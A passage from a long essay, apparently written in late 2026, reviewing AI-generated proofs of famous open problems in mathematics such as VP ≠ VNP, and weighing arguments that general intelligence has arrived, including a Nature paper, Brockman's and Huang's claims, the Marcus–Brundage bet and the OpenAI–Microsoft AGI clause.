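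VP ≠ VNP followed on 23 November. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. The formulas for larger tables have enormously many terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that make the number of steps grow only as a fixed power of the table's size $n$. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

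AI-written proofs from Anthropic and then OpenAI showed that Valiant was right. By Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's version shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}=n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so the expression eventually overtakes every fixed power. The best known method needs about $2^n$ steps, which is far more, so the exact cost of the permanent remains unknown. Computer scientists regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the central open question of their field.

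### How many problems fell

Four famous cases could be lucky ones, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been solved. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four, or two per six months. Mentions measure how much people discuss a problem, not how hard it is, and AI companies have reason to target famous problems. Even so, a list based on mentions is much harder to fill with easy problems than a company's own selection.

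The count is also evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which one might find by trying many possibilities. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, 78 (21%) were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

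OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. Those full solutions account for about 234, or 63%, of the 372. For most of the rest of the 372, the model settled special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Companies don't usually disclose how many problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that evidence about AI in mathematics has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Tao's objections include unreported failures, unknown costs and an unclear amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had picked for interest and difficulty, with $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, about two problems, and the other four models scored zero.

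djbinder's description of frontier AI as "superhuman at finding solutions" is compatible with these low rates. No mathematician could solve 234 open problems from across the subject in a career, let alone in one project. But someone who brings a particular hard problem to a model should still expect it to fail.

### Search and recombination

Early in 2026, many people attributed AI's successes with Erdős's problems to search and recombination. Erdős left hundreds of questions, and experts had spent little time on many of them. A model that knows much of the literature can try one published technique after another on the whole list, and it will solve some of the questions. On this view, the successes involved few new ideas.

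Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems and matched it for 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, said an expert might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months.

The later results refute the part about neglected problems. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and djbinder's ranking consists of problems that people kept writing about. Plain search can't account for the proof of VP ≠ VNP either. The theorem is that no short calculation of the permanent exists, and nobody can prove this by trying calculations one at a time.

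The view that AI recombines existing ideas has held up better. Alon and colleagues write that the unit distance proof depends crucially on ideas that one can, at least in retrospect, attribute to earlier mathematicians. The VP ≠ VNP proofs finish with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, though he thought the two problems could hardly be further apart.

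In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer called the model's solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. It is hard to see why using an old technique in an unexpected place would be creative for a mathematician but not for a model. Many AI proofs do reuse old techniques, but that doesn't show that they fall short of research.

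Some of the proofs also appear to contain new ideas. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two she would have expected, in messages quoted by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*. She did not mean this as a compliment, since she also found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

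### Clear feedback

Mathematics gives unusually clear feedback. A model can propose a step, have the proof checker Lean reject it, and try again thousands of times without human help. Few other fields offer feedback like this, and METR's November results, in which models did worse at tasks that need judgement, suggest that this difference matters. A model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the same model could run a clinical trial or a school.

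### Choosing questions

People chose the questions in all the famous cases. Erdős, Riemann and Valiant each posed a question that later mathematicians found worth decades of effort. Tao (2026) argues that such questions are scarce, even though anyone can produce unlimited open problems. For example, nobody has worked out the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, but the answer would probably teach nobody anything.

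Models make some choices of this kind. Writing a proof that is millions of lines long requires deciding which intermediate statements are worth proving. But these choices serve a goal that somebody else set, and they are easier to judge because an intermediate statement either helps to reach the goal or doesn't. The 2026 results contain hardly any evidence about whether a model can pose a question that would occupy mathematicians for the next fifty years.

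### Proof without understanding

Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, and by that definition Alpöge's millions of lines are not yet a proof.

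Redefining "proof" does not change what happened. In October 2026 mathematicians did not know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and by the end of November they did. Many people say that mathematicians want understanding more than answers, and they can consistently hold that view while accepting that this answer was a discovery.

People can also come to understand a result after it is announced. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample appeared within days. Experts have explained the October result on the zeros of the zeta function, and one called its implications "staggering" (Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)). *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. That is still very long, but a determined team could read it.

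In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) worries that mathematicians will lose the understanding they gain from working through examples, guessing at statements and discovering why the guesses are wrong. Someone who pastes a conjecture into a model and waits an hour or two skips that work. If he is right, a subject could accumulate theorems faster than ever while fewer people are able to use them.

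### What mathematicians concluded

Informed opinion moved quickly over the year. Early in 2026 Epoch AI introduced Litt as an observer who was "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic" about AI in mathematics. By September, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) wrote that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions" and that his profession needed a radical rethink. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had called the unit distance result a milestone in May. Tim Santens described OpenAI's October results as "almost unbelievable", and had previously considered the one about the zeta function "complete science fiction".

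Aaronson's surprise is especially informative because he already had a view about which problems were hard. One was finding $\omega$, where the fastest way to multiply two $n\times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^{\omega}$ steps. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. OpenAI proved in November that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected proving that $\omega$ exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

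The critics mostly dispute the value of the work and the conduct of the companies. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, answered by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all his strange identities. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* makes a better argument in opposing a Caltech contest where participants prompt models to solve open problems. Mathematicians also explain their methods, train students and try not to snatch a result from someone who has nearly reached it, and the letter accuses AI companies of taking the prestige while leaving this work to others.

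In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, but credit for the proof was in question. Rumours about its origin had already spread among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). It is easier to establish how much humans contributed when people outside the AI company write the paper. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They said that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model anyone can buy, had generated all the main ideas, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

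## Claims in 2026 that general intelligence has already arrived

A mathematical proof shows that a model is very good at mathematics, but not that it can do much else. In February 2026, before most of the year's famous proofs, four professors at the University of California San Diego made the broader argument, in the journal Nature, that current language models are already generally intelligent (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). In September the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia made similar claims about GPT-6 Astra, but gave much less argument for them.

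### The argument in Nature

The professors' argument has four premises:

1. Humans have general intelligence. A pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.
2. General intelligence means having mental abilities of sufficient breadth and depth. No sharp line marks how much is sufficient, so clear cases such as humans set the standard.
3. People infer intelligence in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same method is fair for machines.
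4. Current language models show as much breadth and depth as people accept as evidence of general intelligence in one another.

They conclude that current language models have general intelligence, which they take to require both breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (strong performance in those fields). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied mainly on breadth when they made a similar claim in 2023, so the new argument is harder to dismiss because it also requires depth.

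Chen and colleagues also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. They say it doesn't require a human way of thinking or superhuman abilities either. People can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, and nobody counts this against human intelligence.

Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, describes three levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

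- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

The professors judged that the best models had reached the Turing-test and expert levels, and they don't require the superhuman level for general intelligence because few people reach it. By November, AI had produced results in mathematics that most people would count as breakthroughs, which strengthened a part of the argument that was already strong. The case for the expert level is still weakest on practical reasoning, because no contest like an olympiad tests it.

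The argument depends heavily on the word "sufficient". The philosophy blog Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the professors as writing that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". That is true, but comparison with humans and calculators settles only the cases that closely resemble one or the other. A language model has far more breadth than a calculator but lacks things that nearly every human has, such as lasting memories of last week. Someone who judges by breadth will group language models with humans, but someone who cares most about memory may not.

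The professors also loosen their definition of general intelligence as they go. They start with the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and end with sufficient breadth and depth. A system could meet the second definition and still fail the first, just as a good all-round athlete may be unable to swim. In *Turing cycles (2026)*, a blogger criticizes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", but objects more to the question itself.

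### Bodies, goals and learning

Some critics say that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, answered that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious version of the objection is that a generally intelligent system must adapt to feedback from its surroundings, not that it must have limbs. Coding agents are a better reply to this version than Hawking because they adapt to error messages, though their surroundings consist of files and commands.

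Another reader, Daniel Story, pointed out that the professors' starting definition is based on humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, an alien without a body can't do everything on the list. The alien may well be intelligent, but that doesn't show it has general intelligence as the professors first defined it.

Language models also don't choose their own goals, and even agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. The professors accept both points. They compare models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence. Conner thought they dismissed autonomy too quickly. He found it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Agents do set intermediate goals, but a person normally supplies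 the final one, so the disagreement is more about what "general intelligence" should include than about what agents do.

Critics note that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. The professors respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays just as well as one who took a year. This conflicts directly with Chollet's theory. He would call the faster learner more intelligent, and no test result could settle their disagreement.

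The chess example also leaves out models' lack of lasting memory. David Duffy, another commenter, compared this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder in which people struggle to form new memories. He did not think such a deficit would make someone lack general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who treats memory as essential to intelligence, though poor memory still matters to employers.

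### What passing the Turing test showed

The best evidence for the Turing-test level comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article). In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen ran two randomised versions of this game with separate groups of participants, and registered their plans in advance. Each judge talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person.

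| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to adopt the same persona | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges who couldn't tell a system from a person would identify the system as the person half the time. The judges did so 56% of the time with Llama, which was not significantly different from half. With GPT-4.5 they did so 73% of the time, more often than they would with a perfect imitator. They were therefore right about GPT-4.5 27% of the time, while Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

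The result changed few minds about intelligence, and the experiment suggests why. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the models did much worse without instructions to adopt a persona. Those instructions changed how a model talked, but can hardly have made it much more intelligent. GPT-4o also did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turned people's statements into questions. GPT-4o could write working programs and explain chemistry, so a test that ranks the two about equally is measuring something other than intelligence.

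People also disagree about how hard the test should be. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, objects that the conditions were too weak for the result to count as a pass. In a harder test, an expert with several hours could ask about something from the start of the conversation, or teach the other party a new game. But even this test would reward a model for hiding some of its abilities, because a model that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it wasn't human.

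The Turing test's flaws only slightly weaken the argument in Nature, because the professors used the test just for their lowest level of evidence. The argument depends much more on whether the expert-level results show real ability.

### Whether good results show real ability

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of a reply that appeared in Nature. They argue that doing well on benchmarks doesn't show that a system is generally intelligent, even though a generally intelligent system would do well on them. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills and leave out the complications of real situations, and models trained on similar questions can do badly when conditions change slightly.

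They cite medical studies in which models still answered questions correctly after researchers had removed key information. The models were probably guessing from other clues, like a doctor who diagnoses a fracture without seeing the X-ray. Small changes to the questions also made the models' answers unstable. Their scores therefore overstated how well they could use medical evidence.

The three critics' other example is an experiment on judging news sources. Language models often gave the same rating as people but reached it differently. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident ratings even when the material was explicitly uncertain. Chen and colleagues had defended models' false statements by noting that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. The experiment weakens that defence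 because its human participants adjusted their confidence to the evidence far better than the models did. But it dates from 2025, so it can't show how well the models of late 2026 handle uncertainty.

These findings challenge the premise about models' depth but not the professors' definition. If a model's expert-level scores collapse under small changes, it lacks "strong performance" in the professors' sense. More testing can settle how often this happens. Outside the laboratory, a San Francisco shop that an AI system ran by itself lost $62,000 in its first four months, 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without considering the consequences. Many human shopkeepers also fail in their first year, but few fail because they approve too much leave.

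Some of the critics' other evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity depends on how quickly companies adopt a technology as well as on what it can do. They also dismiss AI's solutions to Erdős problems as search and recombination, but proofs from later in the year have made that argument partly outdated.

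The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that people who infer intelligence from behaviour are making an inference to the best explanation. They accept the explanation that best accounts for everything they know, including where the behaviour came from. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not for a shopper who knows that people have been making convincing imitations. The professors call it unfair to demand more evidence from machines than from people, but Maudlin replies that using relevant information is not bias.

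Probability theory supports him. Let $K$ mean that a candidate understands the law and $E$ that the candidate passes a law exam. Then

$$\frac{P(K\mid E)}{P(\text{not }K\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid K)}{P(E\mid \text{not }K)}\times\frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not }K)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the exam a candidate is equally likely to understand the law or not, and that a candidate who understands it passes 90% of the time. A person without notes who doesn't understand the law might pass 1% of the time, so a pass makes the odds 90 to 1 that the person understands it. A model trained on thousands of old exam papers might pass 45% of the time without understanding the law, so a pass makes the odds only 2 to 1. The difference in odds comes entirely from the candidates' histories.

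The same reasoning can favour a model, since one that solves an open problem can't have memorised the answer. Maudlin's point is therefore a reason to give less weight to exam results and more to new proofs.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Maudlin also denies that intelligence consists in behaviour. He asks readers to imagine a lookup table, an enormous list that pairs every possible input with a suitable reply. A machine that only searched the list could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good objection to any definition based purely on inputs and outputs.

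No such table could exist in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{100}=10^{400}$ possible sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because the example only has to show that something could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent, and it does show that. But the size matters when asking what best explains an actual language model's behaviour. The model can't be using a complete table, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way.

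In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that the professors treat people and language models as similar black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so there is no rival to intelligence as an explanation. Engineers built language models, however, and know they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour well enough without any appeal to understanding. To establish that a system was generally intelligent, he would want evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it did.

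Vannacci writes that AGI is possible in principle, but no computer could meet this condition. Everything a program does follows from its instructions and data, so its mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People would also no longer count as intelligent under this condition if neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of brain cells.

A low-level explanation doesn't exclude a higher-level one. The electrical signals in a chess computer explain its move, but so does the fact that the move wins a bishop. "It predicts the next token" describes what a language model outputs, but doesn't explain how the network predicts correctly when the next token is part of a new proof. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", which suggests that the known mechanism explains less than Vannacci supposes.

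Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, also rejects the definition. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces it to functionalism, the view that a system is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Developers train models to produce text that resembles human writing, so he considers it circular to treat that resemblance as evidence of thought. In his view, a model that passes a bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference.

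The charge of circularity is strong against the Turing test, especially when the experimenters tell the model to act human, but weak against results that don't depend on resemblance, such as a working program. Salvaggio accepts this for code, where he finds it hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can program from one that can. He is more concerned about tasks such as comforting a lonely person, where he thinks the words alone aren't enough. That concern is a reason to doubt that a model with "general" intelligence is suitable for everything, but the professors didn't claim that it is.

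Quattrociocchi and two colleagues object to both the evidence and the definition. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. The pigeons gave the right answers without having a human's abilities, so similar behaviour can come from different processes. The critics also accuse the professors of weakening the historical meaning of AGI.

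The history doesn't fully support them. They appeal to a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected reward there. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent works, so a pigeon, a person and a lookup table that earned the same rewards would get the same score. The critics can consistently use this definition to argue that benchmarks cover too few environments, but not that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. The charge that economic definitions are a recent invention is also doubtful, since Gubrud's 1997 paper already described machines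 that could replace human brains in jobs.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The claims about GPT-6 Astra in September were much less careful. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said that when people look back in a few years and ask when AGI was created, "it's going to be about this time" and "it might be about this model". He was more direct with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, telling him, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), "For me personally, I do think we're there."

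Brockman also told Thompson that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to a Chinese summary of the interview by 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. This is hard to test, because if one model falls short, another could still cross the threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a historical claim, not a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without the features of later phones, and Astra might begin an era in the same way. On this reading, Brockman could be right even if Astra isn't AGI, but nobody will be able to tell for some years.

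Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X three days later that "AGI has arrived". In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He didn't mention this standard in September, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), and nobody had shown that Astra could meet it. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, so his claim, even if true, adds little to the published test results.

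Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and "very poorly defined" on the podcast *Sources*. 虎嗅网 counts three answers from OpenAI's leaders about their progress: one expected AGI by the end of the year, one put the company 80% of the way there, and Brockman now treated AGI as a matter of mission and spirit. The article infers from such disagreement that AGI can't have arrived, because its arrival would end the argument. This doesn't follow, because people with different definitions can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

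Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be "amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities". He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Chen and colleagues would answer that no person has all human abilities either. But Walsh's example involves tasks nearly every child can do, which is close to Chollet's own standard for AGI. Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test of the whole.

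Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the definitions of AGI and called the subject "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", but what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Caring for a relative is work even when it is unpaid. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

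Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her reason better supports Majumdar's conclusion that such a claim is undefined rather than false. People can still judge Astra by any particular definition, including the charter's, once they decide which work counts.

The economist Basil Halperin used the ability of a well-educated adult as his definition of AGI, and told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". GPT-5.6 had successfully moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is a fair example of poor reliability, though GPT-5.6 is an older model than Astra. Halperin also argues that if investors expected AI to bring economic growth of 10% a year, real interest rates would be near 10%, which they are not. Interest rates can reflect what investors expect from AI,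 but they don't measure whether a model can think as broadly as a person.

### Proposed tests and a bet

Brockman and Huang named no definition, test or cut-off, so the AGI Society, which is linked to the main conference and journal in AGI research, looked for some. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed over the decades and finds that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

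The older proposed tests vary widely. In the coffee test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. The employment test is whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. A language model without a body can't attempt the coffee test, which the professors in Nature would exclude because it tests movement.

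The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain by pointing to how they built it. This resembles Vannacci's condition, but the two can give opposite results for a language model. The model's designers know the general mechanism, so Vannacci would say they can explain its work. But they usually can't say why the network produced a particular idea, so someone could argue that it passes the Lovelace test. For both the Lovelace test and Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society lists evidence only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra.

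Astra's scores on newer tests range from nearly perfect to less than half. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests don't share a scale, so these percentages don't show that Astra is twice as good at mathematics as at automation.

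The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different models. OpenAI announced its proposed Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's remarks, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. Someone who credits Astra with the discovery is judging the combined abilities of OpenAI's models.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation can't explain Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, because the adapter gave it no hints about the games.

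The most specific list of tasks comes from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they describe four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as a challenge for the most able people.

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel's characters and plot; write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
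| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel that both men accept. Developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but can't use ten entirely separate systems. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost. Brundage therefore needs a 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even.

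Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but fewer would be much weaker evidence against it. Only six of the tasks are for ordinary adults and experts, so a system would need at least two from the hardest group to reach eight. Most well-educated adults will never write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so a system could match them in every respect and Brundage would still lose the bet. The list is considerably harder than the standard of a well-educated adult, although Roytburg describes it as a way to make that standard concrete.

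On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. By December that claim was harder to maintain for the mathematical task, because models were writing new proofs of famous conjectures in computer-checkable form. The panel would still want to see a system translate 20 papers from different fields without failure. Astra's skill at ARC Prize's games is also progress towards the video game task, but unlike most video games, those games are small grids that wait for each move.

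### The AGI clause

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences. Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, had a licence that covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. If the board had declared a model to be AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to that model and later ones. METR's list of AGI definitions includes $100 billion in profits, which was reportedly a financial condition for the declaration under the same partnership.

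The clause gave both companies a reason to be biased. OpenAI could gain control of its best technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could keep its access by insisting that AGI was still far away. This complicates the suspicion that Microsoft's researchers exaggerated GPT-4's abilities in 2023 to help their employer. Microsoft benefited from having a famous partner, but would have been hurt by a formal finding that the partner's model was AGI.

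In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted until 2032 and included models developed after AGI, so it no longer risked losing them as soon as AGI was declared. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first.

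A panel can judge more impartially than OpenAI's board, but its independence doesn't settle what AGI means, and the public announcement didn't define it. Experts who followed Chen and colleagues might have confirmed AGI at once, while those who followed Chollet might have refused for years. The choice of members could therefore have decided a dispute over billions of dollars before the panel looked at any evidence.

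In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with a fixed term, so payments and rights no longer depended on whether anyone had built AGI. When a reporter at the September briefing asked Brockman whether he was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the word was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft, 虎嗅网 reports. A year earlier, "Welcome to the AGI era" might have started a contract dispute, but by September 2026 OpenAI could say it without that risk.

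OpenAI's board once had the power to declare AGI because Microsoft had agreed to accept its decision, not because its members knew better than other people what AGI was. Without such an agreement, nobody has to accept anyone else's declaration that a threshold has been crossed. Brockman had seen more of Astra than most of its critics, so his opinion on what the model could do carries some weight, but he has no special authority over what "AGI" means. Companies that want a declaration to settle anything between them need to agree on the criterion and the evidence as well as the judges, and Microsoft and OpenAI found it easier to agree on a date.

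## What the cases share and why judgements about them diverge

The seven cases used different criteria, and people were not always judging the same kind of system.

| Criterion | Comparison | What people judged | Who made the claim | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: GPT-4 | ChatGPT and humans | An early version of the model, without tools | Microsoft researchers | Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests |
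| A graded scale | Skilled or well-educated adults | Mostly models without added tools | Google DeepMind; Hendrycks and colleagues | The tasks and the combining rule decide the result |
| Learning in unfamiliar settings: ARC-AGI | Earlier models and the median person | A model in one of two harnesses | ARC Prize | The score depends heavily on the harness |
| Usefulness at work: coding agents | Earlier agents | Models with tools | Programmers such as Karpathy | Steady progress could give the same impression |
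| Danger: Claude Mythos Preview | Earlier models | A restricted model with tools | Anthropic | Its advantage in finding flaws is unclear |
| Discovery: mathematics | What mathematicians had managed to prove | Often a company's best unreleased model, sometimes with human help | OpenAI, Anthropic and many mathematicians | People chose the questions, and few understand some of the proofs |
| Resemblance to human intelligence | Individual humans | Language models in general; GPT-6 Astra | Four professors in Nature; Greg Brockman | Good test results may not reflect real ability |

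Most of these claims name a criterion but no cut-off. Bubeck's group never stated how much breadth was enough, no written threshold required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and the professors writing in Nature thought any exact line would be arbitrary. Mathematics is the exception because a conjecture is either open or settled, which is probably why critics there mostly argue about the value of the results and not about whether the models achieved them.

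People also agree more readily that a system is well ahead of its predecessors than that it matches a human. Marcus denied that Astra's results proved AGI, but on its launch day he accepted reports that it was a genuine advance.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

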